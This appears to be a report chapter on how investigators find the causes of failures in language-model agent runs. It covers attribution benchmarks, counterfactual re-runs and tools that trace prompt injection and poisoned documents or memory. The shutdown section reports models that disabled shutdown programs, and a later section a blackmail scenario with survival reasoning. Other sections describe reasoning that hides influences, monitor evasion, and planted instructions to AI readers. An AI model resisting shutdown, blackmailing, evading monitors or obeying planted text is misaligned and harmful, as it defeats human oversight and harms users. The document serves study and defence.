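All scores below are for exact matches with the label, and the rows are ordered from the shortest logs to the longest. The short logs in Who&When are from CaptainAgent's runs.

| Logs | Steps per log | Method | Agent | Step | Source |
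|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (42) | Median 3 | AgentRx, GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | Barke and colleagues |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent (126) | Mean 9 | Step by step, GPT-4o | 35% | 26% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent (126) | Mean 9 | StepFinder | Not tested | 30% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent (126) | Mean 9 | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 68% | 55% | Luo and colleagues |
| Synthetic runs (550) | 8 to 15 | Causal graph | Not tested | 95% | *AgentTrace* |
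| TraceElephant, Magentic-One (91) | About 29 model calls | Agent that searches the log | 67% | 31% | Chen and colleagues |
| τ-bench (39) | Median 36 | AgentRx, GPT-5 | 67% | 43% | Barke and colleagues |
| Who&When, Magentic-One (58) | Mean 52 | Step by step, GPT-4o | 34% | 7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, Magentic-One (58) | Mean 52 | StepFinder | Not tested | 23% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Who&When, Magentic-One (58) | Mean 52 | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66% | 33% | Luo and colleagues |
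| Who&When, Magentic-One (58) | Mean 52 | RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62% | 36% | Luo and colleagues |
| LongRCA (1,140) | Mean 156 | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52% | 24% | Luo and colleagues |

The language models in the Who&When and TraceElephant rows had access to the correct answer to the agents' task. StepFinder did not, so its scores are somewhat better than they look in comparison.

### How reliable the labels are

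These scores measure agreement with people, and people disagree about which step was decisive. Chen and colleagues' experts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step before they discussed their labels for TraceElephant. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If any two different steps count as a full disagreement, 0.64 means that two experts chose the same step about two-thirds of the time.

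Disagreement among experts on this scale can't explain why the best methods find only about a third of the steps in Magentic-One logs. It would matter more for a method that scored 70%, because its remaining errors might be cases where the experts had also disagreed.

Barke and colleagues report a much higher agreement of 0.89, on a similar scale, for 30 runs that three people labelled independently. They present this as evidence that their nine categories are well defined. People can agree that an agent misread a tool's output during a run but disagree about which misreading was decisive.

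A long run can contain several mistakes that could each be labelled as the cause of its failure. In 44 runs by Magentic-One, Barke and colleagues' labellers marked 295 failures, nearly 7 per run. Many of these did no lasting harm, but correcting any one of several others might have been enough to save the run. A benchmark that accepts only the earliest of these marks a later one as wrong, even though it is a useful answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, have more than one acceptable answer. Even among *AgentTrace*'s synthetic runs, which were meant to have a single cause, 12 of the program's 28 wrong diagnoses involved several plausible causes.

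The benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one run they took from Who&When, the original label marks a failure by the web-browsing agent. The planner recovered from that failure by passing the work to the agent that reads files, but an agent later invented a file path, and the run never recovered. A method that named this later step would be right under Barke and colleagues' definition but wrong under the Who&When label.

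Few of the labels rest on an experiment, but those in Who&When Pro do. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's designers took successful runs, planted an error in each, and kept the 12,326 cases that then failed. This gives much better evidence that the labelled step mattered. But agents behave partly at random, so a single failure after planting an error isn't conclusive.

### From planted errors to real failures

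Planted errors can be far easier to find than natural ones. When given full logs to read, GPT-4 found the bug in 68.5% of *AgentTrace*'s synthetic logs, but GPT-4o found only 12.5% of the errors in the short Who&When logs, which are no longer than *AgentTrace*'s. The prompts differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A planted bug contradicts an otherwise correct run, while a natural failure often contains several doubtful decisions that look equally reasonable.

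Planting errors can also leave clues that no real log would contain. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another method on both natural and planted failures, removed data from Who&When Pro that revealed where the designers had put the errors. One of *AgentTrace*'s example logs has the comment "BUG" beside the faulty line of code, though its designers also made a version without such markers.

Errors also tend to be harder to find in longer logs. With the same model, CoLFA found 55% of the labelled steps in the short Who&When logs, 29% in those from Magentic-One and 24% in LongRCA. These sets differ in other ways too, but most of the tests show the same trend. The 83% on Flash is the closest to real use, since Flash works on faults in live cloud services. But half of its logs have three steps or fewer, and GPT-5 found 80% of the errors there without AgentRx.

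These results justify using an automatic diagnosis to decide what to read first in a long run by an unfamiliar agent, but not to close an investigation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that even a diagnosis that matches the label may not help with repairs. To find out, someone would have to correct the diagnosed step, run the agent again and see whether it succeeds.

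## Re-running a language-model agent from a logged step

A counterfactual re-run can test such a diagnosis directly. It is easier with a language-model agent than with a vehicle because most of what the agent receives is text. The investigator restores the agent to its state just before the suspected step, changes one item and lets the agent continue. The investigator does many runs with the change and many without it, then compares how often the agent fails.

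### What the log must contain

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not restart agents from the logs published with Who&When and MAST, because the agents' messages alone are not enough. They ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at every step. A checkpoint is a copy of whatever the agents need to continue from that point, such as the earlier messages in each agent's input and a web agent's browsing history.

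The table lists what an investigator would need for the refund agent, which paid 400 euros because it relied on an outdated limit.

| Saved item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A newer model might refuse a refund that the original paid |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is | The failure rate changes for reasons unrelated to the suspected item |
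| Full input at each step, including standing instructions and tool descriptions | The re-run starts from a different state |
| Scaffolding code | Newer code might shorten a long input or retry a failed call |
| Tool results | The policy file now shows the new limit, so the failure can't recur |
| Outside state, such as accounts, files, web pages and the time | The customer already has the money, so the request looks like a duplicate |

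Recorded tool results are enough only if the agent makes the same calls as before. If the change leads it to make a new call, the investigator needs something that can return a result, such as a copy of the shop's database from that morning. The investigator can't safely use the real payment service, because 50 re-runs could pay 50 refunds.

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It records every call and can change one tool's response to test how the agent reacts. Five agent set-ups passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool did not run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned faulty data. An investigator with many possible items to change might therefore start with tool results that look normal but contain wrong data.

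### Why one re-run proves little

Suppose the refund agent gets its limit from another agent, which sends the message "refunds up to 500 euros are allowed". An investigator restores the state just before the message arrives, makes 100 copies, and sends the message to 50 of them, chosen at random. The agent wrongly pays in 40 of the 50 runs with the message and in 12 of the 50 without it.

The failure rates are 0.80 and 0.24, so the message raises the rate by 0.56. The standard error of this difference is

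√(0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) ≈ 0.083

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.40 to 0.72. The message clearly matters.

A single pair of runs would have been much less informative. Even with an effect this large, the chance that the run with the message fails and the run without it succeeds is only 0.80 × 0.76, or 61%. A single re-run can also make a harmless message look responsible. If the agent paid in 80% of runs with or without the message, one run without it would still have a 20% chance of succeeding.

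Random assignment keeps other differences, such as a model update between two batches of runs, from coinciding with whether a run includes the original message. The investigator also has to decide whether to delete the message or correct it in the comparison runs. Deleting it tests what the agent does with no information about the limit, and changing 500 to 50 tests what it does with the right information.

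### The probability of necessity

The difference of 0.56 is an average effect. Someone investigating a single incident needs the probability of necessity (*PN*), which here is the chance that a run that failed after receiving the message would have succeeded without it.

No experiment can measure it directly, because each run happens either with the message or without it. But the two failure rates limit what it can be. Judea Pearl's bounds for a randomised experiment are

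[*P*(*y* | *x*) − *P*(*y* | *x*′)] / *P*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *PN* ≤ *P*(*y*′ | *x*′) / *P*(*y* | *x*)

where *x* means that the message was present, *x*′ that it was absent, *y* that the run failed and *y*′ that it succeeded. If the left side is negative, the lower bound is 0, and if the right side is above 1, the upper bound is 1. Here the lower bound is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70, and the upper bound is 0.76/0.80, or 0.95.

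The bounds depend on how many runs would fail both with and without the message. Suppose we could see both outcomes for 100 runs, and 80 fail with the message while 24 fail without it. If all 24 are among the 80, then 56 of the 80 failures needed the message, which gives the lower bound of 0.70. The overlap is smallest if the 20 runs that succeed with the message all fail without it. Then only 4 of the 80 fail either way, so 76 needed the message, which gives the upper bound of 0.95.

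More runs would make the two failure rates more precise, but closing the gap between 0.70 and 0.95 requires an assumption. If the message never prevents a failure, the overlap is as large as possible and the probability is exactly 0.70. That assumption may not hold even here, since an implausibly high limit could prompt the agent to check the policy's date. The bounds are also estimates from only 50 runs in each group, and the 95% interval for the lower one is about 0.50 to 0.82.

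### Testing proposed corrections

Ma and colleagues automated this kind of experiment in a tool called DoVer. They had reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 of them uncertain, partly because a long run often contains several separate attempts, each with its own mistake. DoVer therefore tests each attempt:

1. A language model splits the log wherever the planning agent made a new plan.
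2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and gives a reason.
3. It writes a correction, either to the plan or to the planner's instructions to another agent.
4. DoVer restores the checkpoint before that step, inserts the correction and runs the agents three times.

The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two runs but made little or no progress. If they never properly carried it out, the result is inconclusive.

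| Tasks | Attempts corrected | Re-runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus, school mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Ma and colleagues conclude that DoVer verifies or falsifies most suspicions, but 123 of the 234 tests in the first three rows were inconclusive. In one of these, the correction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web-browsing agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three tasks whose tests had been inconclusive. Another test refuted DoVer's suspicion that a missing data file had caused a failure. The correction was to open the file,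 but the agent had already done that, and opening it again didn't help.

The successes are harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues compared the corrected runs with the original failure, not with fresh runs from the same checkpoint without a correction. If, for example, an uncorrected re-run succeeded 20% of the time, a useless correction would still pass the two-out-of-three test about 10% of the time. In the mathematics test, the agents had solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems at the first attempt, so many of the 214 failures may have been bad luck that a plain re-run would also have fixed. This is less of a concern for the Who&When tasks, where the agents had solved only 5 of 57.

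A correction can also make a run succeed without identifying what went wrong. For example, a clearer instruction might help an agent work around a mistake made elsewhere. A run can still fail again after a real error is corrected, as with the refund agent's two outdated documents.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used re-runs to label failures without human annotators in *AgenTracer*. Their program goes through a failed run from the start, asks a language model for a small correction at each step, and re-runs the rest. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error. They also planted errors in successful runs and kept those that then failed. They trained a small diagnostic model on the 2,476 labelled runs that the two methods produced.

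They don't report how often the corrections made a failed run succeed, so their results can't be compared with DoVer's on this point. The language model that writes the corrections is given the right answer to the task. Its prompt tells it not to reveal the complete solution, but a strong hint at a sound step could still make the run succeed. Stopping at the first success also favours early steps, because the published procedure makes only one re-run per step. If each useless correction had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the program would stop at one of the first ten steps 65% of the time, even if all ten were sound.

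With the trained model's diagnoses as feedback, three agent systems improved by 4.8% to 14.2% on later attempts. This is evidence that the feedback is useful, but advice can improve the next attempt without identifying the true cause of the last failure.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

Re-running an agent with different instructions, rather than a single changed message, can test explanations of its motives. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes the nonprofit's experiments with models that were working through a series of mathematics problems and learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models disabled the program meant to shut them down, even after explicit instructions not to.

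One possible explanation was a drive to survive. Another was that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

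| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, without warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Added instruction that the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown requested after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance in this environment. They acknowledged that the resistance might return in other versions, and that the models might have a mild preference for survival that this experiment was too noisy to measure.

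The last row is probably the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist shutdown after finishing the problems, whereas a model that only wanted to finish them would not. The result for the precedence instruction is harder to interpret, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda also told the model in that version to keep requesting the next problem. They did this because it sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently believing this was how to accept the shutdown.

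The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything else as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the other 93% of runs weren't necessarily sabotage. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

Palisade's researchers replied that the resistance did come largely from a drive to complete the task, and that they had never attributed it to a general survival drive. But they reported that giving the shutdown instruction precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment and also found some remaining resistance, which they took as further evidence that small changes of wording matter.

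Ambiguity and a drive to complete tasks can both be causes of the same behaviour, since both can pass the but-for test, like the outdated policy file and the broken checker. A clear instruction was enough to stop the behaviour in the models tested, but the experiment did not show that the drive had disappeared.

Some readers of the DeepMind post thought this drive was the real problem. One argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent will keep finding reasons to do it, and developers can't write an instruction against every such behaviour. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a goal the user sets for one task is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task. To decide between these views, researchers would have to test whether a general instruction to respect human control also works in situations nobody anticipated.

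Palisade Research acknowledges that experiments like its own mostly show that a behaviour can happen, and reveal less about when and why. It plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically. Re-runs are also limited because models may detect that they are in a test. In 89% of the runs where Gemini did not comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning text contained a question about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

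### Which sentences in the reasoning matter

Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected from the model's chain of thought that the instructions were ambiguous, and tested this by changing the instructions. Researchers can also test the reasoning text itself by stopping the model before a sentence and having it write the rest again.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, which averaged 144 sentences each. They made 100 re-runs from each sentence and kept those in which the model replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from runs that included the original sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

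*D* = Σ *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of runs that give answer *a* without the sentence, *q*(*a*) is the share with it, and the sum covers all the answers. The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. In the refund example, where the message raised the share of wrong payments from 24% to 80%, the result would be about 0.73.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits a number has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its 13th sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, did not detect this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

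A model may also repeat an idea after researchers remove it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept re-running the model until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They studied a fictional scenario in which a model faces replacement and can blackmail an executive. For each of four models, they collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

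The sentences about survival were easy to remove and hardly affected the decision. Removing them produced a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, comparable to changing a probability from 50% to 53%. Sentences that formed the plan to blackmail had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalisations more than causes. But removing a sentence doesn't remove whatever in the model produced it, so a tendency towards self-preservation could still have influenced the plan without appearing in the text.

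In the same experiments, Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, and these usually had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, and some types eliminated the blackmail. If an investigator writes a correction into an agent's reasoning and sees no change, the reason may only be that the sentence was unlike what the model would write. This is less of a problem when the investigator edits a tool result or a message from someone else, which the model would not have written anyway.

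### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Macar and colleagues tested this by giving a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose that wrong answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each of those 40, they selected one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

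They then copied the beginning of that text into a prompt without the hint, adding one more sentence each time. The more of the text the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence stood out as the bad one. The text therefore helped cause the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint that had shaped it. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, also appeared 30% less often in reasoning produced with the hint.

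Because Macar and colleagues chose texts that concealed the hint, their result doesn't show how common such omissions are. It does show that an investigator can't rule out an influence just because the reasoning never mentions it. A screening agent may write that it rejected a job applicant for being overqualified, when it would have judged the same CV differently under another name. Macar and colleagues found that names suggesting a different gender or ethnicity changed which considerations a model wrote about, though models almost never mention this kind of bias. An investigator couldn't detect the bias from one application's log, but could by re-running the agent repeatedly with only the name changed.

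Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company's definition of monitorability, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, concerns how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour appears in its chain of thought. According to The Stack, OpenAI's documentation calls the decrease "substantial".

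OpenAI found that Astra could control its reasoning text better than the earlier model, Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its tests indicated that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, an innocent-looking chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence of good behavior than one from Sol.

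Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's Astra model has a looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

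### Evidence from inside the model

When the text is incomplete, researchers with access to the model's internals can examine how it used its input. A language model's attention heads determine how much each new word draws on earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues found that some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, second thoughts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones.

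They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. In the binary-digit problem, this linked the model's decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the point where it noticed the conflict with 19, and then to its explanation of the mistake. For the refund agent, an investigator could block attention to the 500-euro limit in the policy file and see whether the agent became less likely to pay. A large change would be evidence that the agent had used the file, even if its reasoning never mentioned the file.

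These internal measurements agreed only loosely with the re-runs. The effects of blocking attention had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those found by re-running, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures a direct effect while a re-run also includes indirect ones. Blocking can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and they tested these methods on mathematics, not on agents that had done harm. An outside investigator would need the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, to repeat the internal measurements on a real case. Re-runs with a changed input need only a saved state and permission to use the same model.

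## Tracing a bad decision to an attacker's input

An investigator who suspects a particular message can re-run the agent without it. But an agent may have read hundreds of emails, web pages and reviews before it did harm, and an attacker could have planted text in any of them. Before re-running the agent, the investigator needs to find out whether there was an attack and, if so, which texts to suspect.

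### Attack or ordinary fault

Planted text usually contains either an instruction, as in prompt injection, or false information, which researchers call knowledge corruption. False information is harder to distinguish from an honest mistake, because a forged refund policy could contain exactly the same words as an outdated one.

One way to test whether suspicious text caused a bad answer is to remove it and ask again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this test in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* to systems that look up documents in a database before they answer. Their tool, RAGForensics, traces the documents behind a wrong answer, and the operator removes them and repeats the question. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it. The model may have learned something false in training, for example. This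 is only safe to conclude if the tool found every planted document, and a single re-run is weak evidence here too.

If removing a piece of text from the agent's input makes the wrong answer disappear, that text probably contributed to it, but its author may have meant no harm. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the model's input included a joke from Reddit. Removing the joke would probably have removed the advice, even though it wasn't an attack.

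The text itself is sometimes evidence of intent. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) cites a newspaper investigation that found researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, for example in white or tiny letters. A hidden request for a positive review is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

Software can also look for instructions in an input. DataSentinel, for example, tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that diverted it. But this method can't detect a forged policy that states a false limit but contains no instruction.

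### Three ways to rank what the agent read

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "context traceback" for finding the text responsible for a harmful output. The investigator divides the model's entire input into passages and ranks them by how much each contributed to that output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and many methods use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to produce the whole output and how that likelihood changes with a different input.

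Suppose the shop has corrected its policy file and handbook, but the refund agent still pays out 400 euros. Before paying, the agent read eight passages, including a product review with a planted instruction. With all eight in the input, the agent makes the payment with probability 0.90.

| Passage | Probability of payment without it | Drop | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy file | 0.93 | −0.03 | 9% |
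| 2. Staff handbook | 0.92 | −0.02 | 7% |
| 3. Order record | 0.84 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 4. Delivery note | 0.89 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 5. Customer's earlier email | 0.88 | 0.02 | 6% |
| 6. Review with planted text | 0.04 | 0.86 | 51% |
| 7. Another review | 0.90 | 0.00 | 6% |
| 8. Product description | 0.90 | 0.00 | 5% |

The third column shows the result of removing one passage at a time. This takes nine calls to the model, one with the full input and eight with a different passage removed each time. The policy file has a negative score because it gave the agent a reason to refuse.

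Searching by halves takes fewer calls:

1. Give the model only passages 1–4, then only 5–8. The probability of payment is 0.02 with the first group and 0.94 with the second, so keep the second.
2. Test passages 5–6 and 7–8. The probabilities are 0.94 and 0.10, so keep 5–6.
3. Test passages 5 and 6 separately. The probabilities are 0.10 and 0.95, so passage 6 ranks first.

That makes six calls. With 1,024 passages, the search would need 20, compared with 1,025 for removing them one at a time.

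The last column shows each passage's share of the model's attention weight. A program can read all the weights from a single pass through the model, but it needs access to the model's internals.

### Copies and combinations

All three methods can fail when an attacker plants more than one text. If passage 7 contained the same instruction as passage 6, removing either would leave the other, and both would score close to zero. The two outdated documents caused the same problem for the but-for test. Testing each passage by itself would find both copies but miss two texts that work only in combination.

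The Shapley value, also used to divide the credit in the refund case, handles both duplicate passages and passages that work only together. A program adds passages to the input in many random orders and credits each passage for how much it raises the probability of the output. The credit goes to whichever of two duplicates is added first, or to whichever of two passages that work only together is added second, so on average each passage receives about half.

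Computing Shapley values takes many model calls, so Wang and colleagues' tool, TracLLM, combines them with the halving search. At each stage, it normally keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits them again. With 200 passages and 20 random orders, the Shapley values take roughly 1,200 calls, compared with 4,000 without the search. TracLLM also scores each group by removing it and by testing it on its own, then uses the highest score each passage gets from any method.

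Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM's search, using exact Shapley values, finds every text responsible for an output if any one of them is enough to produce it or if all of them are needed. In both cases, the search must keep at least as many groups as there are responsible texts. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as an output that needs one particular text and either of two others.

AttnTrace, a tool from the paper of the same name, uses the model's attention instead. When several planted texts push towards the same output, attention spreads across them and each looks less important. AttnTrace takes 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that the planted texts appear together less often. Within a passage, it averages only the five word fragments that receive the most attention, because attention tends to collect on a few of them, such as full stops. Each sample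 takes one pass through the model, and the passes can run in parallel.

### How well the tools find planted text

RAGForensics works differently from TracLLM and AttnTrace. It retrieves the five documents that best match the user's question and asks a language model whether each one encourages the reported wrong answer. It removes those that do, retrieves again, and stops when it has five documents that don't encourage that answer. If the first five are all planted and the next five are harmless, this takes ten calls to the model.

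Wang and colleagues compared AttnTrace with TracLLM, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, another tool for document databases. The table shows the share of planted passages each tool found and how long it took on average. The database test used five poisoned texts per question. The long documents averaged about 11,000 words, and each contained the same planted instruction in five places.

| Tool | Poisoned database | Long documents | Instruction split into four parts |
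|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 89%, 144 s | 77%, 404 s | Not tested |
| AttnTrace | 96%, 9 s | 81%, 22 s | 87%, 22 s |
| RAGForensics | 99%, 170 s | 42%, 372 s | 12%, 362 s |
| RAGOrigin | 99%, 4 s | 81%, 9 s | 37%, 9 s |

RAGOrigin did at least as well as AttnTrace on the first two tests and was faster. But RAGOrigin and RAGForensics judge each text separately, so they did badly when an instruction was split across texts that worked only together. In a similar test with two texts that worked together, TracLLM found 95% of them in one experiment and 91% in another, compared with 14% and 36% when each text was tested by itself.

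These scores are a poor measure of false positives. TracLLM and AttnTrace normally return five passages, however many the attacker planted. When the attacker had planted only one, about four-fifths of the passages TracLLM returned were harmless. An investigator should treat the passages on TracLLM's list as possible causes, then remove them from the agent's input one at a time and see when the output changes.

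RAGForensics can flag any number of documents. In tests of three attacks on three collections of questions, Zhang and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of innocent documents and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. But RAGForensics checks whether a document encourages the wrong answer, and few innocent documents in such a test would do that. It would probably flag a genuine but outdated policy as readily as a forged one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't trace attacks that cause random errors instead of one chosen answer.

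Investigators often can't access the internals of the model that caused the harm. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace under this constraint by using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to trace outputs from GPT-5. AttnTrace found 92% of the planted passages, and removing the passages it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. The second result is better evidence because it shows that the passages influenced GPT-5's outputs, not only Llama's.

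### Finding the exact words

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, start from the input alone and look for planted instructions in it. Their tool, PromptLocate, works as follows:

1. It divides the text into short segments, with breaks where neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning.
2. It uses a version of DataSentinel to find the earliest segment at which the text so far looks contaminated. Binary search keeps the number of checks low. The tool sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the rest looks clean.
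3. It checks the text after each instruction for material that belongs to the attacker's task, such as a sentence the instruction refers to. Material of this kind makes the genuine text that follows less predictable.

The second step works better than checking segments separately, because an instruction may extend over several of them. The adapted detector alone missed 63% of contaminated segments. The complete tool recovered at least 95% of the planted words in a standard set of attacks. On AgentDojo, a test for agents that use tools, it recovered 73% to 96% of the planted words. Of the words it marked there, 86% to 98% were planted. It took about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics card.

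PromptLocate seems much less reliable on long inputs. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their long documents, about 93% of the word fragments it marked were not part of the attack. They suspect the detector wasn't trained on texts that long.

### Attackers who know the method

The simplest way to trace an output is to ask the model which passages it used, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. In one of TracLLM's comparisons, GPT-4o cited 88% of the planted texts when asked for its sources. When those texts also included an instruction not to cite them, it cited 50%.

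The other tools were harder to evade. Wang and colleagues used a program to rewrite planted texts so that they would still produce the chosen answer but attract less attention. When these attacks succeeded, the planted text still drew enough attention for AttnTrace to identify it every time. However, the test used only 50 questions, and a different attack might do better. Zhang and colleagues added misleading statements to planted documents to make them look harmless, and RAGForensics still missed fewer than 5% of them.

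Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks against the separate steps of PromptLocate. The text it identified still closely matched the planted text, scoring between 0.86 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In these tests, the investigator already knew that the input was contaminated. If a company runs PromptLocate only when an automatic detector flags an input, an attacker who evades the detector also avoids PromptLocate.

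### Innocent text with influence

Traceback ranks passages by influence, so one will come first even if nobody attacked the agent. The Reddit joke would rank highly for the advice about glue, and the correct policy file might rank first for a correct refusal.

One solution is to trace the influential passages first and then check only those for instructions. DataSentinel flagged every clean document as an attack when it was run on whole long documents. When it was run on only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean documents. It now missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type, but a detector that flags every document can't help an investigator tell which ones contain attacks.

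This combination would not flag the Reddit joke, which contains no instruction to the model, as an attack. It would also miss a forged policy file. To distinguish the forgery from an outdated original, the investigator has to find out who put the file there and compare it with earlier versions.

### Planted text in an agent's memory

Some agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose the refund agent reads the planted review on Monday and saves a note that this customer may receive large refunds. On Thursday it retrieves the note and pays. Thursday's transcript contains the note but not the review.

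The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats tracing a bad decision to an attacker's input as a problem of provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from. Text from a web page, document or code repository can enter an agent's memory, stay there unnoticed and affect a later decision. An investigator therefore needs to know where each memory entry came from, whether the agent should have saved it, and which decisions it influenced.

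TracLLM and AttnTrace can do the first part of this search. Their developers tested them on a health-records agent, with three planted entries among the 50 that the agent retrieved from memory. TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted entries and AttnTrace at least 94%. But the developers had put these entries directly into the memory, so the test didn't involve tracing an entry back to the session that created it.

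For the refund agent, an investigator could run the traceback twice. The first run would connect Thursday's payment to the note. The second would treat the note as the harmful output and search everything the agent had read on Monday. This works only if the agent's developer kept Monday's inputs and recorded which session wrote each note.

The agent may also copy the planted information into other memory entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, identifies the entries that first contained the planted text by comparing the memory before and after the session in which it arrived. It records persistence if the agent later retrieves one of those entries, and propagation if the agent, in a later session, writes the content into a new entry or adds it to an existing one that didn't contain it. If the refund agent summarised its notes on Tuesday, for example, deleting Monday's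 note would leave the false permission in the summary. An investigator would need to link the two entries to find every copy.

### From the text to its author

Tracing can lead to the account that posted an attack if the website stores each text under a user's name. Jia and colleagues tested this with reviews of 30 products. Each product had seven genuine reviews and three planted ones that together contained the attack. Against one type of attack, PromptLocate flagged 1% of the genuine reviews and missed 2% of the planted ones. At that 1% rate, a company that investigated 100 such products would make about seven false accusations.

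The account that posted the review may not show who wrote it, because somebody may have stolen the account, shared it or opened it under a false name. To identify the writer, investigators need login times, network addresses and the account's registration details, though a network address may lead only to a shared connection. For a forged policy file, they need the records of who could edit it and who did. A research paper with a hidden instruction lists its authors, but the text doesn't show which of them added the instruction or whether the others knew.

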